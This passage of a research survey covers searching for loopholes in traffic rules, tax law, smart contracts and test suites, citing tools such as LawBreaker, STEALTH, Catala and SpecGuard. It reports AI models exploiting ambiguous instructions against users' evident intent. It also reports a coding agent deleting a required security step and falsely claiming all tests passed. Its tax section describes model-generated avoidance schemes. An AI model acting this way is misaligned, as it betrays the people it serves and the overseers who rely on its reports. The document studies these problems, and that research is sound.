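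The search itself contributed less than these totals suggest. In six combinations of traffic scenario and Apollo version, it covered an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 ways to break the laws, compared with 15 to 24 for randomly generated scenarios. The search was never ahead by more than five.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SLaFE, a later tool that uses language models to model the laws. One model describes what breaking a law would look like, and another turns that description into conditions that guide the search. The search shares what it learns between laws that concern the same stretch of road, such as those about yellow and red lights at a stop line. SLaFE got Apollo to break all ten laws in the test, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per law. The best earlier tool, VioHawk,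 got it to break nine and averaged 9.0 minutes.

Crash reports provide situations that people would be unlikely to think of by reading the law. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct crashes from written summaries and sketches. Autoware, an open-source driving system, then drives through the reconstructions while a monitor checks its driving against California traffic rules.

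### Scenarios that nobody could survive

We learn little about a car from a simulated crash that no car could have avoided. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a valid scenario. The dangerous maneuver must happen as described, and the car under test must have a legitimate response once it can observe the danger.

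Many generators get this wrong because they plan the movements of both cars together. When the description calls for a car to cut in at a short distance, the goal of keeping the tested car safe can push the other car back into its lane, which removes the danger. Or the other car may adapt to the tested car's evasive movements and chase it, turning the close cut-in into a collision.

In Zeng and colleagues' system, a language model drafts the scenario in temporal logic, and every clause names the car it may move and the cars it may take into account. A type checker enforces these restrictions and returns faulty drafts to the model. The system then plans the attack against a car that doesn't react, fixes the attacker's path, and only then plans a response. A monitor rejects any result that doesn't satisfy the formula.

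The system's share of valid scenarios, as measured by an independent check, was 14 percentage points higher than that of a method that needs separate tuning for each type of scenario. The system produced at least one valid scenario from written descriptions for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation.

In that experiment, training a driving system on these scenarios made it fail less often in critical situations. The size of the improvement depended more on the following gap, in seconds, that one clause of the specification required of the model response than on the choice of scenario generator.

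### Blaming the rule or the car

LawBreaker, TARGET, SLaFE and the system built by Zeng and colleagues all take the rule as given and test the car by looking for trips that break the rule. Testing the rule itself requires comparing the monitor's verdict with a judgment that doesn't come from the rule, such as whether there was a crash or whether a reasonable person would blame the driver.

| Verdict of the monitor | What happened | Likely source of the problem |
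|---|---|---|
| The car broke the rule | A crash or a near miss | The car |
| The car broke the rule | Nothing that anyone would blame | The rule, which may be too strict |
| Every car obeyed the rule | A crash that careful driving would have prevented | The rule, which may be too permissive |
| Every car obeyed the rule | A crash that nobody could have prevented | The assumptions behind the rule, if anything |

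These verdicts are only a starting point, because even a valid scenario can give a misleading result if the simulator is slow to pass information to the car. Sun and colleagues ran each reported case at least three times but couldn't rule out this problem.

A trip that LawBreaker counts as a violation probably belongs in the second row. The light turns green while a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and Apollo waits behind it. The formula for Article 38 requires Apollo to start moving because the vehicle ahead does not have priority. Sun and colleagues expected Apollo to overtake and list the case as inefficient driving. But the formula seems at least as much at fault as the car, because the article permits cars to go on green without requiring it, and waiting can be sensible if the vehicle ahead has stopped for a reason Apollo can't see.

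The formula that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate their method has a similar problem. It is meant to encode a law that forbids vehicles to enter a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. As printed, the combined formula reports a violation whenever a crosswalk exists, a pedestrian is walking, and the car is moving inside the crosswalk. The pedestrian doesn't have to be in the crosswalk, so the formula flags the car even if the pedestrian is on the sidewalk. It also flags a car that entered an empty crosswalk and is driving off it as a pedestrian steps onto the road. The printed formula may be shorthand for a stricter one in the software. A critic could expose each problem with a short scenario in which the car is driven safely.

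Crashes without a violation are harder to find in these studies because of how the researchers count crashes. LawBreaker records an accident only if the car also broke a law during the same trip, so a crash in which Apollo obeyed every law wouldn't appear among the 173. TARGET counts collisions separately from violations, but its totals don't show how many of Autoware's 112 collisions happened on trips without a violation. Those trips could reveal gaps in the Texas rules, although Deng and colleagues trace many of Autoware's collisions to its difficulty detecting static or slow-moving vehicles.

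In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found crashes of this kind and deliberately directed their search away from them. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, to search for likely collisions between a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In one example, the car brakes hard and behaves properly at every moment under the RSS distance rules, but the pedestrian still hits its front corner.

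In the original search, the most common type of crash wasn't the car's fault. Corso and colleagues then changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had behaved improperly under RSS. Every crash they then found involved improper driving, in most cases for more than a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

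This filter makes sense for engineers who want to improve the car, but it discards the cases that could reveal a flaw in RSS. To test RSS, someone could reverse the reward and search only for crashes in which everyone behaved properly. Most of these might involve pedestrians who ran into the side of a car. But Corso and colleagues point out that RSS classifies an action as improper only when a collision is already imminent and the car isn't resolving the situation. Under the distance rules they used, a car could therefore approach a crowded crosswalk quickly and still count as behaving properly until it can no longer stop. The full version of RSS also has a rule about places with limited visibility, so it might classify some of these cases differently.

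A language model could help with such a reversed search by suggesting events that the rule doesn't mention. For the following-distance rule, it might list reasons a car could stop faster than its brakes allow, such as a fallen tree, an oncoming truck or a hole in the road. A simulator could then run each event with cars that obey RSS. People would still have to decide which of the resulting crashes to accept.

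### Testing the rule itself

Human engineers found the clearest flaw in RSS. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula for following distance in a joint project with Intel, which had RSS in its test fleet at the time. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. Their modeling showed that the cars can collide before either has stopped, even when the formula puts the rear car's final position behind the front car's.

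This happens when the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking values in the earlier example are swapped, so that b = 8 m/s² and B = 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 meters, because the rear car stops after 51.25 meters and the front car after 50. In the first second, however, the gap shrinks by 3 meters because the front car is braking while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car is then moving at 22 m/s and the front car at 16 m/s, so the gap shrinks by another 4.5 meters before their speeds are equal. The cars therefore need a gap of 7.5 meters, and with 1.25 meters they collide after about two thirds of a second.

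The original proof is correct, because it assumes that b is smaller than B. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a larger b for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. An engineer who followed that advice and raised b above B would go outside the range the proof covers, and nothing in the formula would show it. Koopman and colleagues repaired the formula by adding a condition for the moment when the cars are closest. There is little to debate in this case, unlike the crash with the fallen tree, because both cars brake exactly as the rule expects.

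Koopman and colleagues also describe the danger of conditions changing after a car has chosen its following distance. Slopes, curves, wet brakes and worn tires all affect how well it can stop. In the original example, if the front car brakes on dry road while the rear car reaches a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², the rear car needs a following distance of 117 meters instead of 56.5. A rule that always assumed ice would keep cars so far apart that few people would want to use them. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proof, so that a car can keep a shorter distance on dry roads. The remaining risk is that the car misjudges which region it is in.

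Testing can also reveal errors in a formal model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS for cars that follow one another and proves that they don't collide. It then derives a program from the model for use in simulation. If the model hasn't yet been verified, a counterexample found while testing the program is also a counterexample to the model.

Other flaws appear only when several rules apply at once. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalized traffic rules and checking which ones can conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a conflict they avoided. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, a car caught between that one and a braking car ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

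Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, used language models to revise a rule meant to predict when a self-driving system would stay in its lane. An older program had inferred the rule from data, and the rule's predictions did not match the outcomes of 27 of 198 simulated trips. For such mismatches, the researchers looked for the smallest change to the situation that would make the prediction and outcome agree, and gave this evidence to a language model. All eight models or model settings they tried produced a rule that matched all 198 trips.

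The researchers used the same trips to revise the rule and to score it, which weakens that result. Some models reached full agreement by adding limits that the evidence didn't justify, such as changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". Gaaloul and colleagues warn that such revisions may fit only the trips already observed. Experts gave GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode full marks for the validity of its conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 out of 1.

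An example in their paper illustrates the danger, perhaps by accident. A rule predicts that a moving car is safe if the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away. A simulated trip at 4.2 units fails and one at 4.0 succeeds, so the model changes the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both trips, but it still treats a car as safe when it is almost touching the one in front. A driver would suspect that the inequality is backwards, but the procedure checks the rule only against the data.

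Even a simulator with perfect physics would miss flaws that don't cause crashes. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Probably nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. Hollander recommends mixing many kinds of variation in the same tests, including weather, equipment faults, different countries and drivers who break the law. He also expects AI to help engineers generalize from one discovery to others, for example from the stationary robot to a self-driving car that stays put as a tsunami approaches.

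Hollander founded a company that sells testing tools, and he gives no figures for how many such flaws the approach finds. He also concedes that these flaws seem obvious once discovered but that nobody can list them in advance. A monitor for speed, distance and collisions would have given the delivery robot a perfect score. It would have detected the problem only if it had also recorded whether other people could get past.

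## What do searches for loopholes in laws and contracts show?

People have searched for gaps in tax law far more determinedly than in driving rules, where hardly anyone earns a living from finding them. Companies and wealthy people have long paid lawyers and accountants to find conduct that the text of tax law permits but the legislature didn't intend. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks for ways around the European Union's AI Act, cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's comparison of tax loopholes to software vulnerabilities and of tax advisers to "black-hat" hackers, who attack systems for gain.

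*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) cites US government estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $450 billion on time in 2006. Shelters built from partnerships, trusts and similar entities accounted for $91 billion of that.

A statute is like a formal specification in that its text can differ from its intent. A court that asks how Congress would have treated a scheme it had not foreseen is asking nearly the same question as someone who asks an engineer whether a robot's behavior is acceptable.

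### Evolving a tax shelter

Hemberg and colleagues built STEALTH, a program that searches partnership tax law for profitable schemes without using any taxpayer's data. They tested it on a known scheme called iBOB.

The scheme depends on an asset's basis, which is normally what its owner paid for it. A seller pays tax on the difference between the sale price and the basis. Suppose Mr. Jones controls a partnership that owns a hotel. His share of the hotel is worth $198 and has a basis of $119, so he would have a taxable gain of $79 if the hotel were sold. Before the sale, a family trust that he also controls buys the share for $198. The trust pays with a promissory note that it never intends to honor, and tax on the note is due only when the note is paid. Partnership law then allows the trust to raise the basis to the $198 it has supposedly paid. When the partnership sells the hotel, the taxable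 gain on that share is zero.

Each rule has a sensible purpose. Someone who really pays full price for a share in a partnership shouldn't owe tax on gains made before they joined, and someone who sells on credit may have no cash for the tax until the buyer pays.

STEALTH simulates transactions among two taxpayers and three partnerships, and calculates the tax on each. It evolves a population of schemes, which are sequences of transactions, and a population of audit sheets, which assign weights to suspicious events. If a scheme produces a deductible loss L and the audit sheet gives it a score s, which stands for the chance of an audit, the scheme's fitness is L(1 − s) and the audit sheet's is −L(1 − s). In each generation, the program keeps the fitter members of both populations, recombines them and makes random changes.

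In the first experiment, the audit sheets had no entry that could detect iBOB. The search found iBOB in 34 of 100 runs, usually after the auditors had learned to catch cruder schemes. In the second experiment, the sheets could detect both iBOB and the cruder schemes, and no scheme did well. When Hemberg and colleagues added more layers of partnerships, STEALTH found a variant of iBOB but never settled on a similar-looking sequence that saves no tax.

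This shows that a search can rediscover a scheme when it is given the right pieces. Hemberg and colleagues supplied the hotel, the notes and the partnership shares that iBOB needs, and they acknowledge constraining the search considerably. They also simplified the tax law and coded it by hand. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a later simulation that exposed a loophole in one worked example. Translating the law into formal rules was the main bottleneck there too, because even large language models did it poorly.

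### Tax law as code

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language meant to make it easier to translate statutes into code. Statutes usually state a general rule and add exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude from their income up to $250,000 of the gain. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another cancels the exclusion for anyone who has used it in the previous two years. A Catala program keeps this structure, so a lawyer can compare each paragraph with the code beside it.

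When a Catala program runs on a case, there are four possible results:

| What applies | Result |
|---|---|
| One exception | The exception's value |
| No exception, but the general rule | The general rule's value |
| Two or more exceptions with different claims to apply | A conflict error |
| Nothing | An empty result |

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap. Both warnings are useful, but a tax shelter triggers neither. In the case of Mr. Jones's hotel, a rule applies and gives a definite answer of zero.

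Merigoux and colleagues translated the French rules for family benefits, which come from 27 articles of law and several executive orders, into a program of about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. The program matched the official online simulator on all their test cases. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The law was clear and the mistake was in the software, so this was a success for verification rather than the discovery of a loophole.

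Merigoux and colleagues also showed a Catala version of part of Section 121 to 18 law students who had never programmed. The researchers had planted an error by replacing ≤ with ≥. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and only two of those seven spotted the error. The researchers find this encouraging after a two-hour introduction. But the other five were ready to certify a program that reversed a condition, which is a reason for caution about relying on human review.

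Government use of Catala is still at an early stage. In March 2026, Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) listed two proofs of concept, with the French family benefits agency and the tax authority. Language models may speed up the translation of law into Catala. Heydari and Leowald cite a test on French tax law in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's Catala code was syntactically valid, but syntactically valid code can still calculate the wrong amounts.

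### Searching the text for shelters

*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed skipping most of the hand-coding and having AI search the legal texts themselves. A judge's clerk, a congressional staffer or a tax official would upload a draft, and the software would look for ways to combine it with existing law to avoid tax. The drafters could then change the text before anyone used the strategy.

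A 1974 ruling by the IRS, the US tax authority, created the kind of loophole they hoped to catch. The IRS decided that a company which acquires shares in another company by issuing its own stock has a basis of zero in those shares. A low basis normally hurts taxpayers because it makes the taxable gain larger. But another section of the tax code taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries bought US property, and the taxable amount was the property's basis. The accounting firm PwC therefore had foreign subsidiaries exchange their own stock and large amounts of cash for shares in new American companies. If the basis was zero, there was no tax on bringing the cash home. Van Durme and colleagues quote a professor's warning that every rule made to beat taxpayers eventually hurts the tax collector. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

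A tool that looks for tax shelters must at least be able to apply a statute to a simple case. The most widely used test of this in tax law is SARA, a set of questions based on parts of the US tax code. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) summarizes the research since GPT-3 as showing that models are accurate enough to make deployment worth discussing but have persistent gaps in their reasoning. Scores depend heavily on the setup. *Imprompt* (2026), which tests a way of writing prompts as programs, reports 51.4% accuracy for a step-by-step method, counting every failed run as a wrong answer.

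Some of the questions are defective. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines one from LegalBench, a collection that includes SARA. The question is whether Alice, who has a taxable income of $97,407, owes $24,056 in tax. The full statute sets a tax of $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400, which comes to $24,056.17, so the expected answer is yes. But the excerpt in the question leaves out the rates, so a model that remembers the tax code would pass where a careful one that sticks to the text would fail.

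Finding a tax shelter is much harder than calculating Alice's tax. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested models on 36 past tax strategies, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Each strategy took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. For every strategy, they also wrote a sabotaged version, with one step changed so that the plan fails, and asked the models whether it was at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could make a reasonable legal argument for it.

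| Model | Real strategies judged viable (of 36) | Sabotaged strategies judged viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

An expert would have rejected every sabotaged strategy. When asked whether the strategies were legally correct, the first three models rejected all 36, but that result means little because Blair-Stanek and colleagues had kept revising the sabotaged steps until those models did so.

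They also gave two older models the relevant laws, a client's situation and a goal, and asked them to invent complete strategies. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36 worked. Other models were poor substitutes for the expert, because their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48) and Claude Sonnet 4 graded half the strategies too generously.

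These results expose a problem with the original proposal. Van Durme and colleagues wanted Shelter Check to miss as few strategies as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, because tax lawyers are good at recognizing implausible strategies. But in the later experiments, most of the generated strategies didn't work, and the models of 2025 weren't reliable enough to filter them before a lawyer saw them. That makes the review expensive, since many of the lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

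One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, as the researchers found no earlier description of it in court decisions, IRS documents or elsewhere. A fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. It closes the losing bet while the client owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in more money, and the fund closes the winning bet when most of the gain goes to them. If one bet loses $100, the other gains $100, and the client's share falls from 90% to 10% in between, the client reports a loss of $90 and a gain of only $10.

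Two newer kinds of test need less grading. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment in which models search old versions of real regulations, and a judge model checks whether they have found the loophole that regulators later closed. The later amendment provides the answer, although information about it may be in a model's training data. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), lawyers planted flaws in real legislation, for instance by slightly narrowing a definition that many safeguards depend on. The altered laws are like the mutants used to test programs, and each takes a lawyer 3 to 10 hours to make.

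### Models that exploit an ambiguity

All these models were asked to look for weaknesses. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models would use a weakness without being told to look for one. Each model received a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with that goal.

In the simplest scenario, the model has gold rings, a goal of keeping as many as possible, and a user whose request for "some" of them it must comply with. Giving the user a single ring satisfies the literal request but probably not what the user meant. Llama 3.1 70B gave away just one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Both did so even when they had 10,000 objects. When asked separately, they always answered that the user wanted more than one.

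A second scenario used rules of the form "A and B or C". For example, clients who live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity might pay 30% tax, while everyone else pays 10%. The rule can mean (A ∧ B) ∨ C or A ∧ (B ∨ C). The two readings differ only when A is false and C is true, as with a donor who lives in New York. Choi and colleagues swapped the two rates to see whether the model changed its reading to suit its goal. They ran the same test with a card game in which the model's goal was to score points.

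Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most in both versions, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, though none did so consistently. Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generally didn't exploit loopholes. In the card game, all the larger models knew that their opponent would want them to get fewer points. The tax results are harder to interpret, because a model that thinks the government wants low taxes isn't knowingly defying it by choosing the lower rate. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o said that the government would prefer the higher tax in fewer than 40% of their answers, sometimes reasoning that high rates hurt the economy.

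The experiments tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on simple ambiguities, but they suggest a way to prompt a critic. An engineer could tell a model to move as many crates as possible under the warehouse rule and see which reading it chooses, rather than ask it whether the rule is ambiguous.

### Contracts that run as code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds money and pays it out according to its code, without a judge reading the code first. A critic can therefore demonstrate a loophole by running transactions on a simulated copy of the ledger. If the transactions leave the sender richer, the contract permits that behavior, and nobody has to trust the critic's interpretation of the code.

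The profit is less conclusive evidence of what a contract's developers intended. Someone who buys a currency through one contract and sells it at a higher price through another also makes a profit, and the developers of both contracts may be happy with that. A simulated profit proves a loophole only if the caller was not meant to be able to take the money, as with other people's deposits.

Even in this field, people have sometimes put intent above the code. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained tens of millions of dollars. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger so investors could recover their money. A minority thought the code should stand and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency.

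Tax law offers a similar measure of success because, as Van Durme and colleagues point out, it reduces to an amount of money owed to the government. The warehouse rule has no such number. Nobody gains money when the arm swings, so a search program needs a measure of danger before it can look for the worst behavior the rule permits.

### What a court can do

A tax strategy that satisfies every word of the code can still fail in court. Courts may read a statute in light of its purpose, and they may apply general rules against abuse, such as the economic substance doctrine. Hemberg and colleagues describe this doctrine as requiring that a transaction have real economic content and a business purpose. A sale to one's own trust for a note that nobody will pay probably has neither. The discoverers of the new strategy from o1-preview think it is "probably a loser in court", according to TaxProf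 Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026).

This protection has limits. Some American business owners used their tax-free retirement accounts to own special export companies, whose commissions Congress had exempted from tax. The IRS challenged the arrangement, but a federal appeals court allowed it in *Summa Holdings* because Congress had explicitly enacted both tax breaks. Van Durme and colleagues think Congress could have prevented the combination with one sentence when it created the accounts in 1997.

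A court can protect against a missed loophole in a statute, but a proof checker can't do the same for a formal specification, so a missed loophole matters more there. Courts also act after the event, which works for unpaid taxes because people can pay them late with interest, but doesn't undo an injury to a worker's hand.

An engineer might add an anti-abuse rule to the specification, such as "the robot must not do anything that defeats the purpose of the distance rule". A checker would then need a definition of that purpose, which the engineer had failed to write down. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) addresses a legal rule of this kind, the Dutch *actio pauliana*, which can undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt debtor's creditors. The researchers wrote the structure of the rule in Catala by hand and used a language model to supply the inputs, including judgments about vague terms. The conclusion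 follows reliably from those inputs, but its correctness depends on the model's judgment.

Heydari and Leowald accept a similar limit. They aim to prove results for matters such as deadlines, but for vague standards they promise only that an argument covers every required step and that the steps connect. They also describe how precedents can reduce vagueness. Suppose a court decides that a ban on vehicles in a park covers mopeds, because a moped's motor and speed endanger pedestrians. A later court must then ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger, but it can still decide either way about an ambulance. The people who write a specification can make it less vague in the same way, by ruling on single cases and keeping those rulings as permanent tests. Engineers can collect these rulings before anybody gets hurt.

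### Patches and combinations

Closing a loophole often leaves another nearby. Hemberg and colleagues mention a tax shelter called BOSS. After auditors learned to detect it, promoters came up with a variant, "Son of BOSS", that the new checks missed. Numerical limits can leave gaps too. Before 2004, a partnership could choose whether to adjust its basis when a share changed hands. An amendment that year made the adjustment mandatory for partnerships with a built-in loss of more than $250,000, so a partnership with a loss of $249,000 still had a choice.

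STEALTH offers weaker evidence of an endless race between schemes and audits. In its third experiment, new schemes repeatedly spread quickly and the audit sheets slowly caught up, but Hemberg and colleagues had designed the experiment to produce this pattern by forcing every audit sheet to ignore one type of event. In the second experiment, where the sheets could cover everything, the race ended at once. Whether patching ever finishes therefore depends on whether the patches can cover every kind of scheme, and the simulation doesn't show whether they can in real tax law.

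The 1974 ruling, the export companies and iBOB all combine rules that look reasonable separately. Two of the 36 strategies that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected instead come from flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax act. Combinations are especially hard for people to find because there are so many. 100,000 legal texts form about 5 billion pairs, but a new text adds only 100,000 more. Van Durme and colleagues therefore expect checking a draft to be thousands of times faster than searching all existing law.

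This lesson applies to only some formal specifications. If every rule only forbids certain behavior, adding a rule can't create a loophole, because the behaviors permitted by both rules are a subset of those permitted by either one (S₁ ∩ S₂ ⊆ S₁). Such rules can still contradict each other, as the distance rule and the fire rule do. Tax law is different because it contains exemptions and because its rules often depend on numbers calculated under other rules.

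Safety specifications can have the same structure. Suppose the warehouse robot's base must not move when a person is within 1 meter, unless the robot is in service mode, which mechanics use to steer it out of tight corners. Another team later adds a rule that a robot with a nearly empty battery switches to service mode, so that it stops accepting orders and drives to its charger. Each rule makes sense to the people who wrote it, but together they allow a robot with a low battery to drive into a worker. A solver would find this sequence of events if someone asked it for one in which the base moves near a person, and the best time to ask is when the second team submits its rule.

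## When can a reported flaw be checked without trusting the reporter?

A critic that notices the low-battery loophole can write that service mode and the battery rule may interact dangerously near people. This is a prose objection, a flaw described only in words, which a machine cannot check. The critic can instead return a counterexample, a specific history in which the battery is at 4%, service mode is on, a worker stands 0.8 meters from the base, and the base is driving at 1 meter per second. A program can check this history against the rules and confirm that they permit it, and the result does not depend on whether the critic is careful, careless or trying to mislead.

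A report of a loophole claims that a behavior b is in S, the set of behaviors the specification permits, but outside I, the set its authors would accept. A machine can determine whether b is in S, but only people can say whether it is in I. For example, the warehouse's operators might not mind what the base does in the charging lane, because a locked gate keeps everyone out of it. If the critic gives only a prose objection, the reader has to work out which behavior the critic means before either claim can be checked.

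### Levels of evidence

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) ranks the kinds of evidence that can support a finding that a programming task's description contradicts its tests.

| Level | What the critic supplies | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model judgment | A verdict | A model believes there is a conflict |
| Executed disagreement | A runnable specification and a test it fails | The two disagree on that case |
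| Property testing | Many generated tests or counterexamples | Broader evidence about the cases explored |
| Machine-checked certificate | A proof | The formal versions of the description and the tests are inconsistent |
| Certificate plus human review | A proof and a person's comparison with the sources | The formal versions also match the original texts, in that person's judgment |

They add that a verdict at any level is only as reliable as its interpretation of the task.

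A claim about everything a system could do needs a proof. For example, "no program can satisfy both the description and the tests" covers infinitely many programs, so a thousand failed attempts to write one don't prove it. A single permitted behavior is enough to show a loophole, and running it through a checker proves that the specification permits it. A critic with a good counterexample therefore gains little from a more elaborate proof, but it would need a proof to show that no loophole of a given kind exists.

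### Certifying a contradiction

Biyani and Dvijotham built their tool, SpecGuard, because coding agents often cheat when they can't pass a test honestly. In one case a corrupted test conflicted with a security step that the task explicitly required. The agent deleted the step and reported that all tests passed. SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. One model plays three roles:

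1. The first agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output.
2. The second agent translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to repair or judge them.
3. The third agent writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the function and compares the result with the output the test requires.

Lean then checks the theorem that the connector covers every translated test and that at least one comparison fails. The first agent can't see the tests because a corrupted test might otherwise get into the specification.

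In one example from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the task is to print years with four digits, so year 1 should appear as 0001. Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the test to expect 001. The first agent wrote a function that pads a year with zeros to four characters, and the second recorded the expected output "001". The connector ran the function on 1 and got "0001", which differs from the expected output. Lean can confirm the mismatch by calculation, without searching for a proof.

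If the translations are faithful, the tests are too strict as a specification, because they reject every program that does what the description requires. But Lean can't check whether the Lean function means the same as the English description.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, and measured false alarms on the uncorrupted versions. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task directly and took the majority vote of five answers.

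| Method | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

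With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that when it missed a conflict, it usually returned "inconclusive", which warns the user that the task hasn't been cleared. When the judge missed a conflict, it always declared the task free of conflict. A user who held back SpecGuard's inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

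False alarms matter more in practice than in this experiment because most real tasks are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of those 50 and also 57 sound tasks, while the judge would flag 30 of the 50 and 22 sound tasks. Someone has to work out which reports are right, and SpecGuard at least gives that person a short specification and a particular test to compare.

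A reviewer with Lean experience examined 60 certificates, 15 from each model, to see how often they rested on a bad translation. The reviewer rated 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Four of the spurious certificates came from Kimi K3 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, while the reviewer rated all 30 from the two Claude models faithful or close to it. The sample came only from tasks that had a real conflict, so the results don't cover the certificates behind false alarms.

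One of the certificates was vacuous. The task was to fix a plotting library so that saving a certain figure works, and the corrupted test expected an error instead. The Lean specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "test failed" regardless of what the test expected. The theorem therefore had nothing to do with the test, even though Lean accepted the proof and the verdict happened to be right.

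Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 of the wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the connector, 20% to the specification, 8% to the translation of the tests and none to Lean's proof checking. In SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of certified conflicts rose from 51.1% to 67.0% when the second agent received the original test alongside the corrupted one. Comparing the two tests shows what is in dispute, but someone auditing a new task has no correct original.

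"Inconclusive" is the right answer when the description doesn't cover the behavior that the corrupted test checks, as in 51 of the 349 tasks. In one task, the description was about the dimensions of stacked matrices, but the corrupted test checked a product of two matrices. SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" because the specification contained nothing to compare with the test. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, SpecGuard certified a conflict in 32% of runs on such tasks. The first agent may have taken the behavior from the code, which is reasonable if the code is right, but then the certificate no longer compares the tests with the description alone.

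Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts by searching GitHub for phrases such as "wrong assertion". SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with a certificate and one based on execution. It wrongly found no conflict in one and was inconclusive about the other twelve. People had already noticed all 22, so conflicts that nobody has spotted may be harder to detect.

The method finds contradictions, so it misses specifications that are merely too permissive. Suppose the warehouse has the rule about the base and a test that requires the arm to stay slow near a dummy. A robot with a stationary base and a slow arm satisfies both, so there is no conflict to certify, even though the test includes a requirement that the rule lacks. If the test suite doesn't cover the arm either, comparing it with the specification reveals even less.

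### Hardware bugs that pass every test

A machine can also help confirm that a check is too permissive. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that a chip's own tests accept. Engineers simulate a chip before manufacturing it, and a program called a scoreboard compares the simulated outputs with the expected ones. The scoreboard acts as a specification because it determines which behavior passes. In OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, one component's scoreboard skips every pulse that has the wrong period, and therefore lets through bugs that alter this timing.

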